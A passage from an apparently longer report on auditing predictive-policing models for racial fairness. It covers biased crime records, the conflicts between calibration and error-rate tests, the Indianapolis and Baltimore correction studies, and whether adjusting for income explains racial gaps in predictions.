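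Suppose the two districts, North and South, have equal populations, and most residents are white in North and Black in South. Each has 1,000 offences a year, of which police record 430 in North and 520 in South. A model learns this pattern perfectly and predicts 430 and 520 recorded offences for next year, in which nothing changes. The police department divides its patrols in proportion to the predictions.

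| Test | Against recorded crime | Against true offences |
|---|---|---|
| Equal average predictions | Fails: 430 and 520 | Fails: 430 and 520 |
| Calibration | Passes: where the model predicts 100, police record 100 | Fails: a prediction of 100 means 233 offences in North and 192 in South |
| Equal average error | Passes: no error in either district | Fails: 570 too low in North, 480 too low in South |
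| Proportional patrols | Passes: South has 54.7% of patrols and of recorded crime | Fails: South has 54.7% of patrols and 50% of offences |

The patrol result would change if the department ranked small areas instead. In the earlier example with five areas per district, a department with two cars sent both to South, far more than South's share of recorded crime. With four cars, it sent two to each district. That even split fails the patrol test when compared with recorded crime, but it happens to match the true offences.

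### Why the records cannot reveal label bias

Now suppose a better-informed analyst changes the predictions to 475 for each district. The total is the same as before, and the model no longer overstates South relative to North. But compared with the police records, its predictions are now 45 too high in North, which has 430 recorded crimes, and 45 too low in South, which has 520. The model fails calibration because the same prediction corresponds to different recorded counts in the two districts. It also fails the patrol test because equal predictions lead to equal patrols. An auditor with only police data would reject this model and approve the old one.

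No test that measures predictions against biased records can detect label bias, because the calculation doesn't include true offences. If South had only 600 offences and police recorded about 87% of them, the records would still show 520, and every result in the middle column would be the same.

Comparing average predictions avoids this problem because it doesn't require a crime count to check the predictions against. But a model would also fail this test if South really had more crime, so a failure does not show that the records are biased.

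An auditor can still calculate how biased the records would have to be to overturn a result. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this approach in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* for court risk scores, which predict rearrest although courts care about reoffending. They found that even small biases in arrest data could undermine a conclusion about fairness.

South's predicted count is 1.21 times North's, so the whole gap could come from recording if South's recording rate were also 1.21 times North's. The auditor then has to judge whether that difference in recording is plausible for the crime in question. It is not plausible for homicide, but it might be for theft or burglary, given that victims in one Bogotá district reported crimes about twice as often as victims in another.

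### Why the tests conflict

Better records would not end every disagreement about fairness. If recorded counts average 430 in one group's areas and 520 in the other's, a model whose predictions match those averages cannot also give both groups the same average prediction. It can do both only if the recorded averages are equal.

A similar conflict arises when software simply flags areas where it predicts crime the next day. Suppose police record a crime in 60% of flagged areas and 20% of unflagged ones, in both mostly Black and mostly white areas. Suppose also that the software flags half of the mostly Black areas and a quarter of the mostly white ones.

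| Per 100 areas | Mostly Black | Mostly white |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, crime recorded | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged, no crime recorded | 20 | 10 |
| Not flagged, crime recorded | 10 | 15 |
| Not flagged, no crime recorded | 40 | 60 |
| Share of crime-free areas flagged | 33% (20 of 60) | 14% (10 of 70) |
| Share of areas with crime missed | 25% (10 of 40) | 50% (15 of 30) |

A flag is equally reliable in mostly Black and mostly white areas. But a crime-free area is more than twice as likely to be flagged if its residents are mostly Black, and an area with crime is twice as likely to go unflagged if its residents are mostly white.

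This was the subject of a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a risk score used in courts. As Fogliato and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that, among defendants who were not rearrested, Black defendants had received high-risk scores more often than white defendants. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, and other critics replied that Black and white defendants with the same score were rearrested at about the same rate. Both sets of figures were correct, and several researchers then proved that a score cannot in general have both properties when the groups' rearrest rates differ. Berk and Elzarka (2019), in *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment*, describe the policy debate that followed as a "contentious stalemate".

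Defenders of calibration want a prediction to mean the same thing for everyone. If a department adjusts its predictions to ignore a reliable difference in risk, they argue, more people become victims, many in the neighbourhoods the adjustment was supposed to help. Defenders of equal error rates care about who bears the mistakes. A resident of a quiet street gains nothing from knowing that flags are equally reliable across the city if her street is flagged more often because of crime elsewhere.

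Which error matters more depends on what officers do when they arrive. Missed areas matter more if patrols mostly deter burglars, while needless flags matter more if patrols mostly lead to stops and searches. In the table, the missed areas are disproportionately white, and the needless flags fall disproportionately on Black areas. A fairness test cannot determine which error is worse, because none of the formulas includes what police do.

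Equal reoffending rates would not necessarily remove the gaps in error rates between Black and white defendants, which some people regard as a harmless by-product of unequal rearrest rates. Fogliato and colleagues tested this by supposing that an extra 12% of white defendants had reoffended without being caught, which would raise white reoffending to the rate recorded for Black defendants. The gaps grew under most assumptions about which defendants those were. COMPAS gave low scores to 48% of the white defendants who were rearrested, so if most of the uncaught reoffenders also had low scores, it missed an even larger share of white reoffenders than the records suggest.

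The exercise shows that equal offending would not by itself make an existing score fair. It does not show that the two groups reoffend equally. That assumption is more believable for drug offences than for robbery and assault, where police records give little reason to think that white offenders escape arrest more often.

### Penalising unequal patrols

Researchers can build a fairness requirement into a model's training instead of testing the finished model. In 2018, Mohler, Raje and colleagues did this with PredPol's self-exciting formula in *A penalized likelihood method for balancing accuracy and fairness in predictive policing*. This is the Indianapolis study, which two of PredPol's founders co-wrote. The company decided not to adopt the study's method.

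For each racial group, they calculated the share of the group's residents who lived in the day's hot spots, averaged over all days. They then squared the difference between each pair of groups and added up the results to get a measure of unfairness, *F*. If hot spots cover 2% of Black residents and 1% of white residents, that pair adds 0.01², or 0.0001. An ordinary model chooses the parameters that make the recorded crimes most probable, which means maximising a quantity called the log-likelihood. The penalised model maximises:

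log-likelihood − χ*F*

When the analyst sets a larger χ, patrols become more even but the model becomes less accurate. The model evens out patrols partly by using the racial make-up of each grid cell as an input, so a model that leaves out race could not make the adjustment this way.

Mohler and colleagues trained both versions on crimes from 2012 and tested them on 2013, choosing 50 cells a day, each 300 metres on a side. They ran separate models for aggravated assault, robbery, burglary and car theft. Without the penalty, the model produced the unequal patrols described earlier. With the penalty, patrols per resident were nearly even for robbery and car theft. For assault and burglary, they were 20–35% higher for Black and Hispanic residents than for white residents. The hot spots moved towards downtown and towards mostly white areas in the north and south of the city.

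The penalty made the model much less accurate. Mohler and colleagues measured accuracy by dividing the share of crimes inside the hot spots by the hot spots' share of the city's area, so random guessing scores 1. The ordinary model scored 30% to 250% higher than the penalised one. Since both chose the same number of cells, the penalised model captured 23% to 71% fewer recorded crimes. It still did far better than chance, with scores from 6 to over 15.

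The penalty equalises patrols per resident, not patrols relative to crime. In North and South it would push the department towards an even split, which is correct, but it would do the same if South had three times as many offences. Mohler and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can remove bias if biased arrests have inflated the records for minority neighbourhoods, but takes police away from those neighbourhoods if they really have more victims. They leave it to others to decide which is true of a given city.

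For the four crimes studied, the second danger looks more serious, at least for assault and robbery, where victim surveys indicate real differences in risk. The penalty would make more sense for drug arrests, but a department worried about drug arrests could stop predicting them.

A useless model can also pass a fairness test. Wheeler (2022) describes in *New paper* how he and a colleague won a prize in a National Institute of Justice contest to predict reoffending. They skewed their predictions so that nobody counted as high risk, which satisfied the contest's fairness rule. Similarly, a model that predicted no crime anywhere would have the same average prediction for every group.

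### Rebalancing the training data

Another approach changes the training data instead of the model. *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) tested this in a simulation of Baltimore. It used a generative adversarial network, in which one program generates data and another classifies data as real or generated. The network learned where crimes had occurred and produced 60 patrol locations with a similar pattern. Each officer within 700 feet of a crime had an 85% chance of detecting it. The simulation assigned each crime to a racial group at random, in proportion to each group's share of the neighbourhood's residents.

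To rebalance the data, Barman and Barman replaced 30% of the 2019 training crimes with synthetic ones, drawn equally from each racial group, and retrained the model.

| Baltimore, 2019 | Black detection rate | White detection rate | Black ÷ white | Black − white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 3.44% | 6.70% | 0.51 | −3.3 points |
| Rebalanced data | 4.93% | 1.59% | 3.11 | +3.3 points |

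Rebalancing reversed the gap but left it the same size. Barman and Barman attribute this to the fixed number of officers, since patrols added in one place must come from another. That explains why one group's rate falls when the other's rises, but not why the gap reversed instead of closing.

Their explanation for the direction of the change, that the synthetic crimes gave Black neighbourhoods more weight in the training data, is also doubtful. About 62% of Baltimore's residents are Black, according to the census figures that Wu and Frias-Martinez use, and the simulation had three racial groups: Black, white and neither. Drawing a third of the synthetic crimes from each group would probably have reduced the weight of Black neighbourhoods.

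Chance may account for much of the change. The model produces somewhat different patrol locations each time it is retrained, and with only 60 officers, relocating a few can alter the detection rates considerably. Barman and Barman report a Black-to-white ratio of 0.51 in the rebalancing test, about 0.09 in a test of other settings and 15,714 in their main results, all for what appears to be the same Baltimore setup in 2019. This single comparison of two trained models is a useful warning that such a correction can overshoot, but it cannot show how much of the shift came from rebalancing.

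The figure of 15,714 also shows that a ratio can be very large when the gap is small. It is an average of monthly ratios, and the average gap is only 1.6 percentage points. A gap of 1.6 points gives a ratio of 1.08 if the rates are 21.6% and 20%, 17 if they are 1.7% and 0.1%, and 161 if they are 1.61% and 0.01%. As the smaller rate approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit while the number of people affected barely changes.

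The highest monthly ratio, 35,582, cannot describe real detections. Baltimore's data contained about 4,000 crimes a month, so if officers detected even one crime assigned to a white resident, that month's ratio could not be much above 4,000. Presumably the software replaced a white rate of zero with a tiny number to avoid dividing by zero. Anyone reporting such a ratio should also give both rates.

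The Indianapolis penalty and the Baltimore rebalancing were both meant to increase fairness, but the penalty moved patrols towards white areas and the rebalancing moved them towards Black areas. Mohler and colleagues measured patrols per resident and treated a high number as a burden, while Barman and Barman measured detections per crime and treated a low number as neglect. A city that asked for "fair" patrols without specifying a measure could get a shift in either direction.

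### Is the accuracy cost real?

Accuracy fell more in Indianapolis than in some other studies. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) applied a penalty to COMPAS data and cut a gap in error rates between groups from 0.242 to 0.130, while accuracy fell only from 68.1% to 67.8%. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (2020) reports similarly small losses of accuracy where an agency selects a fixed number of top-ranked cases, much as police select hot spots.

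Part of the difference probably comes from what each method tried to equalise. The COMPAS penalty left more than half of the gap in place. The public-policy work aimed to find an equal share of each group's true cases, so a group with more cases could still receive more attention. Equalising patrols per resident regardless of crime rate means departing much further from the data.

However, all these studies measured accuracy against recorded outcomes. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this overstates how much accuracy a model loses when it is made fairer. When they adjusted a model trained on COMPAS data to rate Black and other defendants high risk at nearly equal rates, its measured accuracy fell by 31% for Black defendants and 4.5% for everyone else. Because accuracy was measured against rearrest rather than reoffending, the adjusted model may actually have become better at predicting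 reoffending.

The logic is sound, as the example of North and South shows. Changing the predictions from 430 for North and 520 for South to 475 for each creates an error of 45 recorded crimes in each district. If offending is equal in the two districts, the new predictions reflect it better, even though they match the records less well. But suppose police record half of all offences in both districts, so that North has 860 offences and South has 1,040. The same change then produces the same error against the records but makes the predictions a worse guide to offending, so a department cannot tell from the size of the error which case it is in.

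In cases between these extremes, a correction can go too far. If South had 10% more offences than North, the best split of the predicted total of 950 would be about 452 for North and 498 for South, and equal predictions would overcorrect. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai concede that a fairness constraint could correct too much or too little. They argue that it does not reduce public safety if it corrects by no more than the bias in arrests, so its effect on safety depends on how large that bias is.

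The study offers thin evidence that biased arrests explain the racial gap in risk scores. It had no measure of true offending. It found that Black defendants' risk scores were 12–19% higher than those of otherwise similar people, and noted that another study had found a gap of about 11% in pretrial detention. It treats the similarity as a strong sign of biased arrests. But a gap in detention does not measure bias in arrests, and the two numbers could be close for unrelated reasons.

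Theoretical work reaches a similar conclusion under stated conditions. Blum and Stangl, in *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019), studied yes-or-no prediction models trained on data that misrepresent one group. They proved that requiring a model to find the same share of positive cases in each group can recover the model that is most accurate on the true data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, extended the proof to many more kinds of data. The proof holds only if the most accurate model on the true data is already fair and the bias stays within certain limits. To check either condition, a police department would need information about true offending, which it lacks.

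Wu and Frias-Martinez tried to estimate unreported crime within the forecasting model. One part of their neural network predicts true crime from past records and mobile-phone data on people's movements. Another part estimates each census tract's reporting rate from factors such as poverty and unemployment. During training, the software multiplies predicted true crime by the reporting rate and compares the result with recorded crime. It chooses hot spots using only the estimate of true crime. In tests on Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago, this method made predictions fairer overall than a fairness penalty did, but less accurate.

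The loss of accuracy is hard to interpret, because the researchers again scored the forecasts against recorded crime, which a successful correction should match less closely. The gain in fairness is also uncertain. The researchers fit only the product of the crime and reporting estimates to the data, so the network could double one and halve the other without changing the fit. They separate the two by assuming that poverty and unemployment affect reporting but not crime. If poor areas also have more crime, the model may wrongly attribute some of that crime to a difference in reporting.

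For place-based counts, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai show that a drop in recorded accuracy does not prove a loss of public safety, but they do not show that equalising predictions would bring a forecast closer to the truth. Their data concern individuals and arrests, whereas most place-based models use crimes that victims report, and those reports can overstate or understate crime. If the records understated crime in South, a penalty that moved patrols out of South would increase the forecast's error, yet an auditor comparing patrols per resident would record an improvement.

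## Whether income explains a racial gap

A police department whose model predicts more crime in mostly Black areas may argue that those areas are poorer and that poor areas have more crime. The Markup's archive of PredPol predictions partly supports this. In some of the places it covered, all the public and subsidised housing was in areas that the software targeted more than the median area. But police may also record a larger share of offences in poor areas, and then income would explain the gap in predictions without justifying it.

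### Raw and conditional disparity

The fairness tests in the previous section did not adjust for income. One of them used the raw disparity, which is the difference between two groups' average predictions. The conditional disparity is the difference that remains after adjusting for chosen covariates, for example by comparing mostly Black and mostly white areas with similar incomes.

Suppose a city has 100 mostly Black census tracts and 100 mostly white ones, and a model predicts 50 crimes a year in every poor tract and 20 in every richer one.

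| | Mostly Black tracts | Mostly white tracts | Predicted crimes per tract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 80 | 20 | 50 |
| Richer | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Average prediction | 44 | 26 | |

The raw disparity is 18 predicted crimes per tract, a ratio of 1.7. The conditional disparity is zero, because the model predicts the same number of crimes for Black and white tracts in the same income band. The whole gap comes from a larger share of mostly Black tracts being poor.

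Developers decide whether a crime-prediction model uses income as an input, and auditors separately decide whether to adjust for income when they judge its output. For example, PredPol's formula used no income data, but an auditor could still compare its predictions for poor Black and poor white areas.

If income is a model's only input, though, adjusting for income is pointless. The model must give every poor tract the same prediction, so its conditional disparity is zero even if the records for poor Black and poor white tracts are very different.

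The conditional disparity can also depend on how the auditor weights the income bands. If the model predicted 55 crimes in poor, mostly Black tracts and its other predictions stayed the same, the gap would be 5 among poor tracts and zero among richer ones. The average gap would be 4 using the income mix of the mostly Black tracts, 1 using that of the mostly white tracts, and 2.5 using that of all 200 tracts.

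With many covariates, each band would contain too few tracts to compare. Researchers then often use a propensity score, here the probability that a tract is mostly Black given its covariates (for example, 0.8 for a poor tract and 0.2 for a richer one). Li and Li (2022), in *Using propensity scores for racial disparities analysis*, describe three common ways to weight a comparison by this score and recommend choosing the target population deliberately. They also note that an adjusted comparison needs weaker assumptions than a causal claim about race. The comparison describes how predictions differ between similar places but doesn't explain why.

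### Two cities with the same predictions

The predictions above could come from a city where police record every offence, or from one where every tract has the same number of offences but police record half of those in poor tracts and a fifth of those in richer ones.

| | City with complete records | City with uneven records |
|---|---|---|
| Offences in a poor / richer tract | 50 / 20 | 100 / 100 |
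| Share recorded in a poor / richer tract | 100% / 100% | 50% / 20% |
| Predicted crimes in a poor / richer tract | 50 / 20 | 50 / 20 |
| Average offences, Black / white tracts | 44 / 26 | 100 / 100 |
| Average prediction, Black / white tracts | 44 / 26 | 44 / 26 |
| Raw disparity | 18 | 18 |
| Conditional disparity | 0 | 0 |

After adjusting for income, the model shows no racial disparity in either city. That result is reasonable in the city with complete records, where every prediction is correct. But it misses a problem in the city with uneven records, where a department that divided patrols in proportion to the predictions would send 63% of them to mostly Black tracts, which have only half the offences. The raw disparity has the opposite weakness, because it suggests a problem even in the city where the predictions are correct.

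A finer measure of income would not help tell the two cities apart, since they differ only in offences that nobody recorded, but evidence from outside the police data might. In the national victim survey, people in the poorest households suffered serious violence at nearly three times the rate of those in the richest, so for robbery and assault a real city probably looks more like the one with complete records. For drug possession, it probably looks more like the one with unrecorded offences. The Chicago study of arrests also gives reason to suspect that police respond differently to richer and poorer areas.

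The homicide check described earlier could also help if an analyst pooled several years of homicides separately for all the poor tracts and all the richer ones. If the poor tracts had about 2.5 times as many, the same ratio in robbery records would be easier to believe.

### Four roles for income

A causal diagram uses arrows to show what affects what. Income can appear in at least four positions in such a diagram, and each position supports a different adjustment.

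| Role of income | Diagram | Should an auditor adjust for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of offending | income → offences → records → prediction | Yes, as a rough substitute for adjusting for offences |
| Channel for past discrimination | past discrimination → income → offences → records → prediction | Yes, to isolate what the model adds; no, to measure the whole inherited gap |
| Stand-in for race | income ← race → records → prediction | No, because income has no effect of its own here |
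| Driver of police attention | income → patrols and searches → records → prediction | No; correct the records instead |

*Extremely Disadvantaged Neighborhoods and Urban Crime* (Krivo and Peterson, 1996) tests whether disadvantage affects crime equally in Black and white neighbourhoods. If it does, differences in disadvantage could account for the difference in their crime rates. The theory behind the hypothesis is that very poor neighbourhoods offer less access to jobs and have few working- and middle-class families to keep local institutions going, which weakens social control. Disadvantage in this sense is broader than low income. Two tracts with the same median income could differ in all these respects, so a gap that remains after adjusting for income might still reflect disadvantage.

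Suppose discrimination in hiring and housing made Black residents poorer, and poverty then raised crime. The forecast could be accurate, and the gap in predicted crime would still have a racial cause. An auditor should adjust for income to test whether the software treats Black areas worse than equally poor white ones. She should not adjust for it when measuring how much the forecast adds to the burdens of people already harmed by discrimination, because that would remove the part of the gap that arose because discrimination made them poorer.

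**Income as a stand-in for race.** Suppose instead that each tract has 20 recorded crimes, plus 20 if it is poor and 10 if it is mostly Black, perhaps because officers search more people there. A model given income but not race will predict 48 crimes in poor tracts and 22 in richer ones. Poverty explains only 20 of that difference of 26. The other six come from race, and income partly stands in for race in the model because most of the poor tracts are mostly Black.

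An analyst can avoid this by including race when estimating the model and then giving every tract the same value for race when predicting. If that value is halfway between the two groups, the predictions become 45 and 25, and the raw disparity falls from 15.6 to 12.

Researchers disagree about when to call such a variable a proxy. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, defines a proxy as a part of the model that is closely associated with race and influences the output. By that definition, income would be a proxy in all these examples if the association is close enough. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) describes a narrower definition by Prince and Schwarcz, which also depends on why the variable is predictive. It would cover the six crimes that income predicts through its association with race, but not the 20 that poverty itself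 causes. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) surveys the definitions and concludes that no single one is clearly right and that the term covers a group of related concerns.

If departments patrol poor areas more heavily, a larger share of the crime there gets recorded. Adjusting for income then hides the error, as in the city with uneven records. Race can also affect records independently of income. *Black Neighbors, Higher Crime?* (Quillian and Pager, 2001) combined surveys from Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore with census and police data. Residents perceived more crime where young Black men made up more of the population, even after adjustment for two measures of the crime rate and other neighbourhood characteristics. People who perceive more crime may call the police more often, though the study measured perceptions and not calls. Adjusting for income would leave any resulting gap visible.

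In a real city income probably plays all four roles at once, in proportions that vary with the type of crime.

### Dividing a gap into two parts

Computer scientists have tried to calculate how much of a gap a factor such as income can justify. *Handling Conditional Discrimination* (Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders, 2011) divides the total gap into an "explainable" part and a "bad" part. Its example is a university with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants, where 80% of the women apply to medicine and 80% of the men to computer science.

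| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Rate without bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15% | 25% | 20% |
| Computer science | 35% | 45% | 40% |
| Whole university | 19% | 41% | 24% of women, 36% of men |

The total gap is 22 percentage points. The explainable part is the gap that would remain if each programme had accepted men and women at the average of its male and female rates, which is assumed to be the unbiased rate. This part is 12 points, and it arises because more women applied to the more selective programme. The other 10 points are bad discrimination.

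For crime counts, the explainable part is:

Σ (share of Black tracts in the band − share of white tracts in the band) × unbiased count for the band

In the example where mostly Black tracts have ten extra recorded crimes, recorded crimes average 46 in Black tracts and 24 in white ones, a gap of 22. The unbiased counts are 45 for poor tracts (the average of 50 and 40) and 25 for richer ones (the average of 30 and 20). The explainable part of the gap is 0.6 × (45 − 25), or 12, which leaves the ten crimes that the example added for race.

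An analyst might more naturally use the plain averages for all poor tracts (48) and all richer tracts (22). The explainable part would then be 15.6 and the bad part only 6.4. Žliobaitė and colleagues warn against this method because, when the disadvantaged group is over-represented in a category, it counts some of the discrimination as explainable.

In both cities, however, the formula classifies the entire raw disparity of 18 crimes as explainable. It assumes that any discrimination in the historical data was based directly on the sensitive attribute, with no redlining, the researchers' term for discrimination hidden in a related factor. A police force that records more crime in poor areas breaks that assumption.

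To use the method, someone must also decide which factors count as explanations. Žliobaitė and colleagues leave that to the law or to experts. The choice matters because, in their census data, family relationship accounted for much of the income gap between men and women, but two of its categories, "husband" and "wife", reveal a person's gender.

*Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making* (Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, 2013) developed the approach further, using one or more explanatory factors. Its techniques removed almost only the undesirable part of the gap, while earlier methods that equalised overall rates overcorrected and disadvantaged the other group. This is an improvement if the explanatory factor is legitimate. But the researchers judged success by the same division of the gap into explainable and undesirable parts,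 so their experiments could not show whether that division was right.

### Deciding which causes are acceptable

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, base the decision on a causal diagram. They call a factor a resolving variable if race or gender affects it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower acceptance rate than men overall because they applied to more competitive departments, but a slightly higher one after adjusting for department. Someone who thinks applicants chose their departments freely would call department choice a resolving variable.

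An analyst can start as a sceptic, who objects to every causal path from race to the prediction unless it passes through a resolving variable, or as a benevolent observer, who objects only to paths through a variable she has labelled a proxy.

Neither label works well for income in the two cities. An auditor who calls income a resolving variable accepts the paths through both offending and patrols, so she clears the model in both cities. If she calls it a proxy, she objects to both paths and rejects a correct forecast in the city with complete records. Kilbertus and colleagues recognise that a fuller analysis would judge each path separately, but consider this tedious in practice.

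A simpler solution is to make offences the resolving variable instead of income. It is then acceptable for income to affect records through offences, but not through patrols. This gives the right answer in both cities, but an auditor can use it only if they know how many offences there were.

Even that might not always be enough, because Kilbertus and colleagues prove that no test based only on observed data can always detect an unacceptable path from race to a prediction, even when the data include the true outcome. They construct two causal diagrams that produce identical data. In one, the best predictor relies on a resolving variable that causes the outcome, while in the other, race affects that predictor directly. The data match because the effects balance exactly. Under stronger assumptions, an auditor can sometimes use data to tell such diagrams apart, but has to justify those assumptions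 from knowledge of how police produce the records.

The researchers also show how to remove a proxy's influence from a simple linear model by subtracting its effect on the other inputs. If the city with uneven records treated poverty as a proxy, it would subtract 30 crimes from each poor tract and predict 20 everywhere. The counts would be far too low, but the department would correctly rank all the tracts as equal. In the city with complete records, the same subtraction would omit 30 real offences from every poor tract.

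The amount to subtract has to be the causal effect of poverty, which may differ from the observed difference between poor and richer tracts. In the stand-in example, the observed difference was 26 and the causal effect was 20.

### Adjusting for too little or too much

An adjustment can mislead by leaving out a relevant factor (omitted-variable bias) or by including one that does not justify the decision (included-variable bias). *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018), by Jung and colleagues, measured both in 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York between 2008 and 2011.

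The study examined which people officers frisked after stopping them. Officers may frisk someone to find a weapon, so the researchers treated the chance that a person was carrying one as the legitimate reason for a frisk. They trained a model on people whom officers had frisked, used it to estimate that chance for everyone in a later set of stops, and compared Black and white people with the same estimated chance.

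| What the comparison adjusts for | Odds of a frisk for Black people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon | About 2 |
| Estimated chance of carrying a weapon, and location | 2.0 |

Adjusting for everything removed most of the gap because it included reasons such as "furtive movements", which officers recorded more often for some racial groups but barely predicted a weapon. Adjusting only for the chance of a weapon made the gap larger than the unadjusted gap. Among the people police stopped, an estimated 2.7% of white people and 1.5% of Black people had weapons, so officers had less reason to frisk the Black people.

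Jung and colleagues also tested whether omitted factors could account for the result, since officers may notice things they don't record. They found that Black people would still have faced higher odds of a frisk if a hidden factor had tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. The result is therefore fairly robust, but it covers only people whom police had already stopped.

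To test a place-based forecast this way, an auditor would need to know how many offences occurred. An officer who frisks someone usually learns whether that person has a weapon, but officers on patrol don't learn how many burglaries went unreported. If the auditor used recorded crime instead, the model would pass in the city with uneven records, because it predicts those records perfectly. The method would suit forecasts of shootings much better, since police learn of nearly all of them.

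Replacing "poor" with "heavily patrolled" in the tract example illustrates over-adjustment. Suppose police heavily patrol 80 of the mostly Black tracts and 20 of the mostly white ones, and record 50 crimes in each heavily patrolled tract and 20 in each of the others. The numbers are the same as in the original example, so adjusting for patrols reduces the gap to zero. Few people would accept this adjustment as a defence of the forecast, because the patrols may have produced the extra records. Adjusting for past arrests or stops has the same problem.

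Audits of individual risk scores often adjust for factors that might explain a racial gap. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined the racial gap in high COMPAS scores among defendants who did not go on to reoffend. Adjusting for age, gender, number of prior offences and severity of the charge reduced the gap, but it remained large. The true unexplained gap could be larger if biased policing inflated some defendants' records, or smaller if the analysis left out a factor that predicts reoffending.

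An adjusted racial gap can also depend on which cases are analyzed. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* found that the adjusted relationship between an offender's race and the likelihood of arrest changed with the areas and types of crime included. Its regressions fit the data poorly, and it concluded that they could not support any causal claim about race. An auditor who publishes a single adjusted gap should show how much it changes under other reasonable choices.

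### The Communities and Crime data

Many researchers test fairness methods on a public dataset called Communities and Crime. It combines the 1990 census, a 1990 survey of police departments and the FBI's 1995 crime figures, according to fairml's *Communities and Crime Data Set*, the documentation for a statistical software package. The full dataset covers 1,994 American communities, with more than a hundred social and economic measures for each. Models usually predict the number of violent crimes reported to police per resident, rescaled to make communities easy to compare.

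Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013) were the first to study how to limit the effect of an attribute such as race in linear regression, and they used crime prediction as one of their tests. They used propensity scores to separate out the part of a gap that chosen explanatory factors could justify. They fitted models that predicted as accurately as possible while keeping either the average prediction or the average error equal across groups. The models controlled the effect of the attribute in the sense that they met these constraints.

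*Two-stage Algorithm for Fairness-aware Machine Learning* (2017) divided the data the same way. Before any adjustment, the 970 communities with a larger Black share of the population had an average recorded crime rate of 0.35 on the dataset's scale, 2.7 times the average of 0.13 in the other 1,024. The researchers then allowed their fairness method to treat two factors as explanations for differences between the groups: the percentage of women who were divorced and the percentage of immigrants who had arrived in the previous three years. The method's results improved significantly and came very close to those of ordinary regression, which has no fairness constraint.

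Accepting two explanatory factors therefore removed most of the loss caused by the constraint. Neither factor measures offending, and either could stand in for something else. Income was not one of the two, so the result does not show how much of the gap income explains.

An analyst who wanted to explain away a racial gap in these data could choose from many factors besides income. *Causal Inference for Social Discrimination Reasoning* (2016) ranked the dataset's 124 attributes by how strongly they correlated with race and, separately, with violent crime. Forty-eight were in the top half of both rankings, compared with about 31 expected if the rankings were unrelated.

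Another way to adjust is to compare communities with the same recorded crime rate. *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification* (2020) did this for communities where more than half the residents were Black. The model's predictions depended strongly on race before the adjustment and still depended on it afterward. The remaining gap could appear even if the records were unbiased. Suppose two towns both have a recorded rate of 0.2, but one resembles towns that average 0.35 and the other resembles towns that average 0.13. A model with imperfect information will tend to predict too much crime in the first town and too little in the second.

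The dataset has several weaknesses as evidence about race and income:

- The target is recorded crime, so nobody can use it to tell the city with complete records from the one with uneven records.
- fairml's version leaves out several measures of police staffing and workload, which an analyst would need to study police attention.
- The census figures are five years older than the crime figures, and both are now more than thirty years old.
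- Each row is a whole community, so the data cannot show differences between the neighbourhoods of one city.

Researchers also define the racial groups differently. Some count only communities with a Black majority, while the division into 970 and 1,024 must use a much lower threshold, since Black people made up far less than half the population. *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) uses no threshold. It describes each community by ten percentages covering race, age, foreign birth and limited English, and removes other inputs that relate directly to race or immigration. These differences make the studies' results hard to compare, even though the data are the same. The dataset is convenient for comparing algorithms, but it is of little use for judging whether a police forecast is fair today.

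### Is it fair to compare like with like?

The best argument for adjusting for income is that equal treatment means treating similar places alike. In the tract example, a department could equalise the average predictions at 35 by scaling down the prediction for every Black tract and scaling up the prediction for every white one. A poor Black tract would then have a prediction of about 40 and a poor white tract about 67, although police recorded 50 crimes in each. If the records are complete, residents of the Black tract would get less protection from the same amount of crime because of their neighbours' race.

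That harm could be serious. *Reducing racial disparities in crime victimization* (Harvey and Mattia, 2022) describes Black Americans as substantially less safe than white Americans, with a persistently higher risk of becoming victims. PredPol made a similar argument when it declined to adopt the method its founders' Indianapolis study proposed for evening out patrols. The argument is much stronger for shootings and robberies than for drug possession.

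Critics object that adjusting for income treats it as unrelated to race. In the example, 80% of mostly Black tracts and 20% of mostly white ones get the high prediction. If the difference in poverty behind these figures results from past discrimination, a conditional disparity of zero means only that the model passes on the disadvantage equally to anyone who is poor. A resident whom officers repeatedly stop because her neighbourhood is poor is no better off if they would also stop people in a poor white neighbourhood.

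The forecast can still be accurate despite this objection, and hiding real crime from the department would not undo the discrimination. But the objection matters to how the department uses the forecast. More street lighting and help for victims in poor Black areas may reduce an inherited disadvantage, while more stops and searches may add to it. The raw disparity shows how unequally either response would be divided between Black and white areas, so a department should publish that disparity even when income explains all of it.

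Policing may also affect income. A 2019 study cited by The Markup found that Operation Impact, a New York programme that increased policing in hot spots, lowered the educational performance of Black boys from those neighbourhoods. Poorer results at school could mean lower earnings later. An auditor who adjusted for neighbourhood income years afterwards would then leave some of the harm done by policing out of the measured racial gap. Using income figures from before the programme could reduce this problem, but those figures would still reflect any earlier policing.

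## Which disparities the law counts

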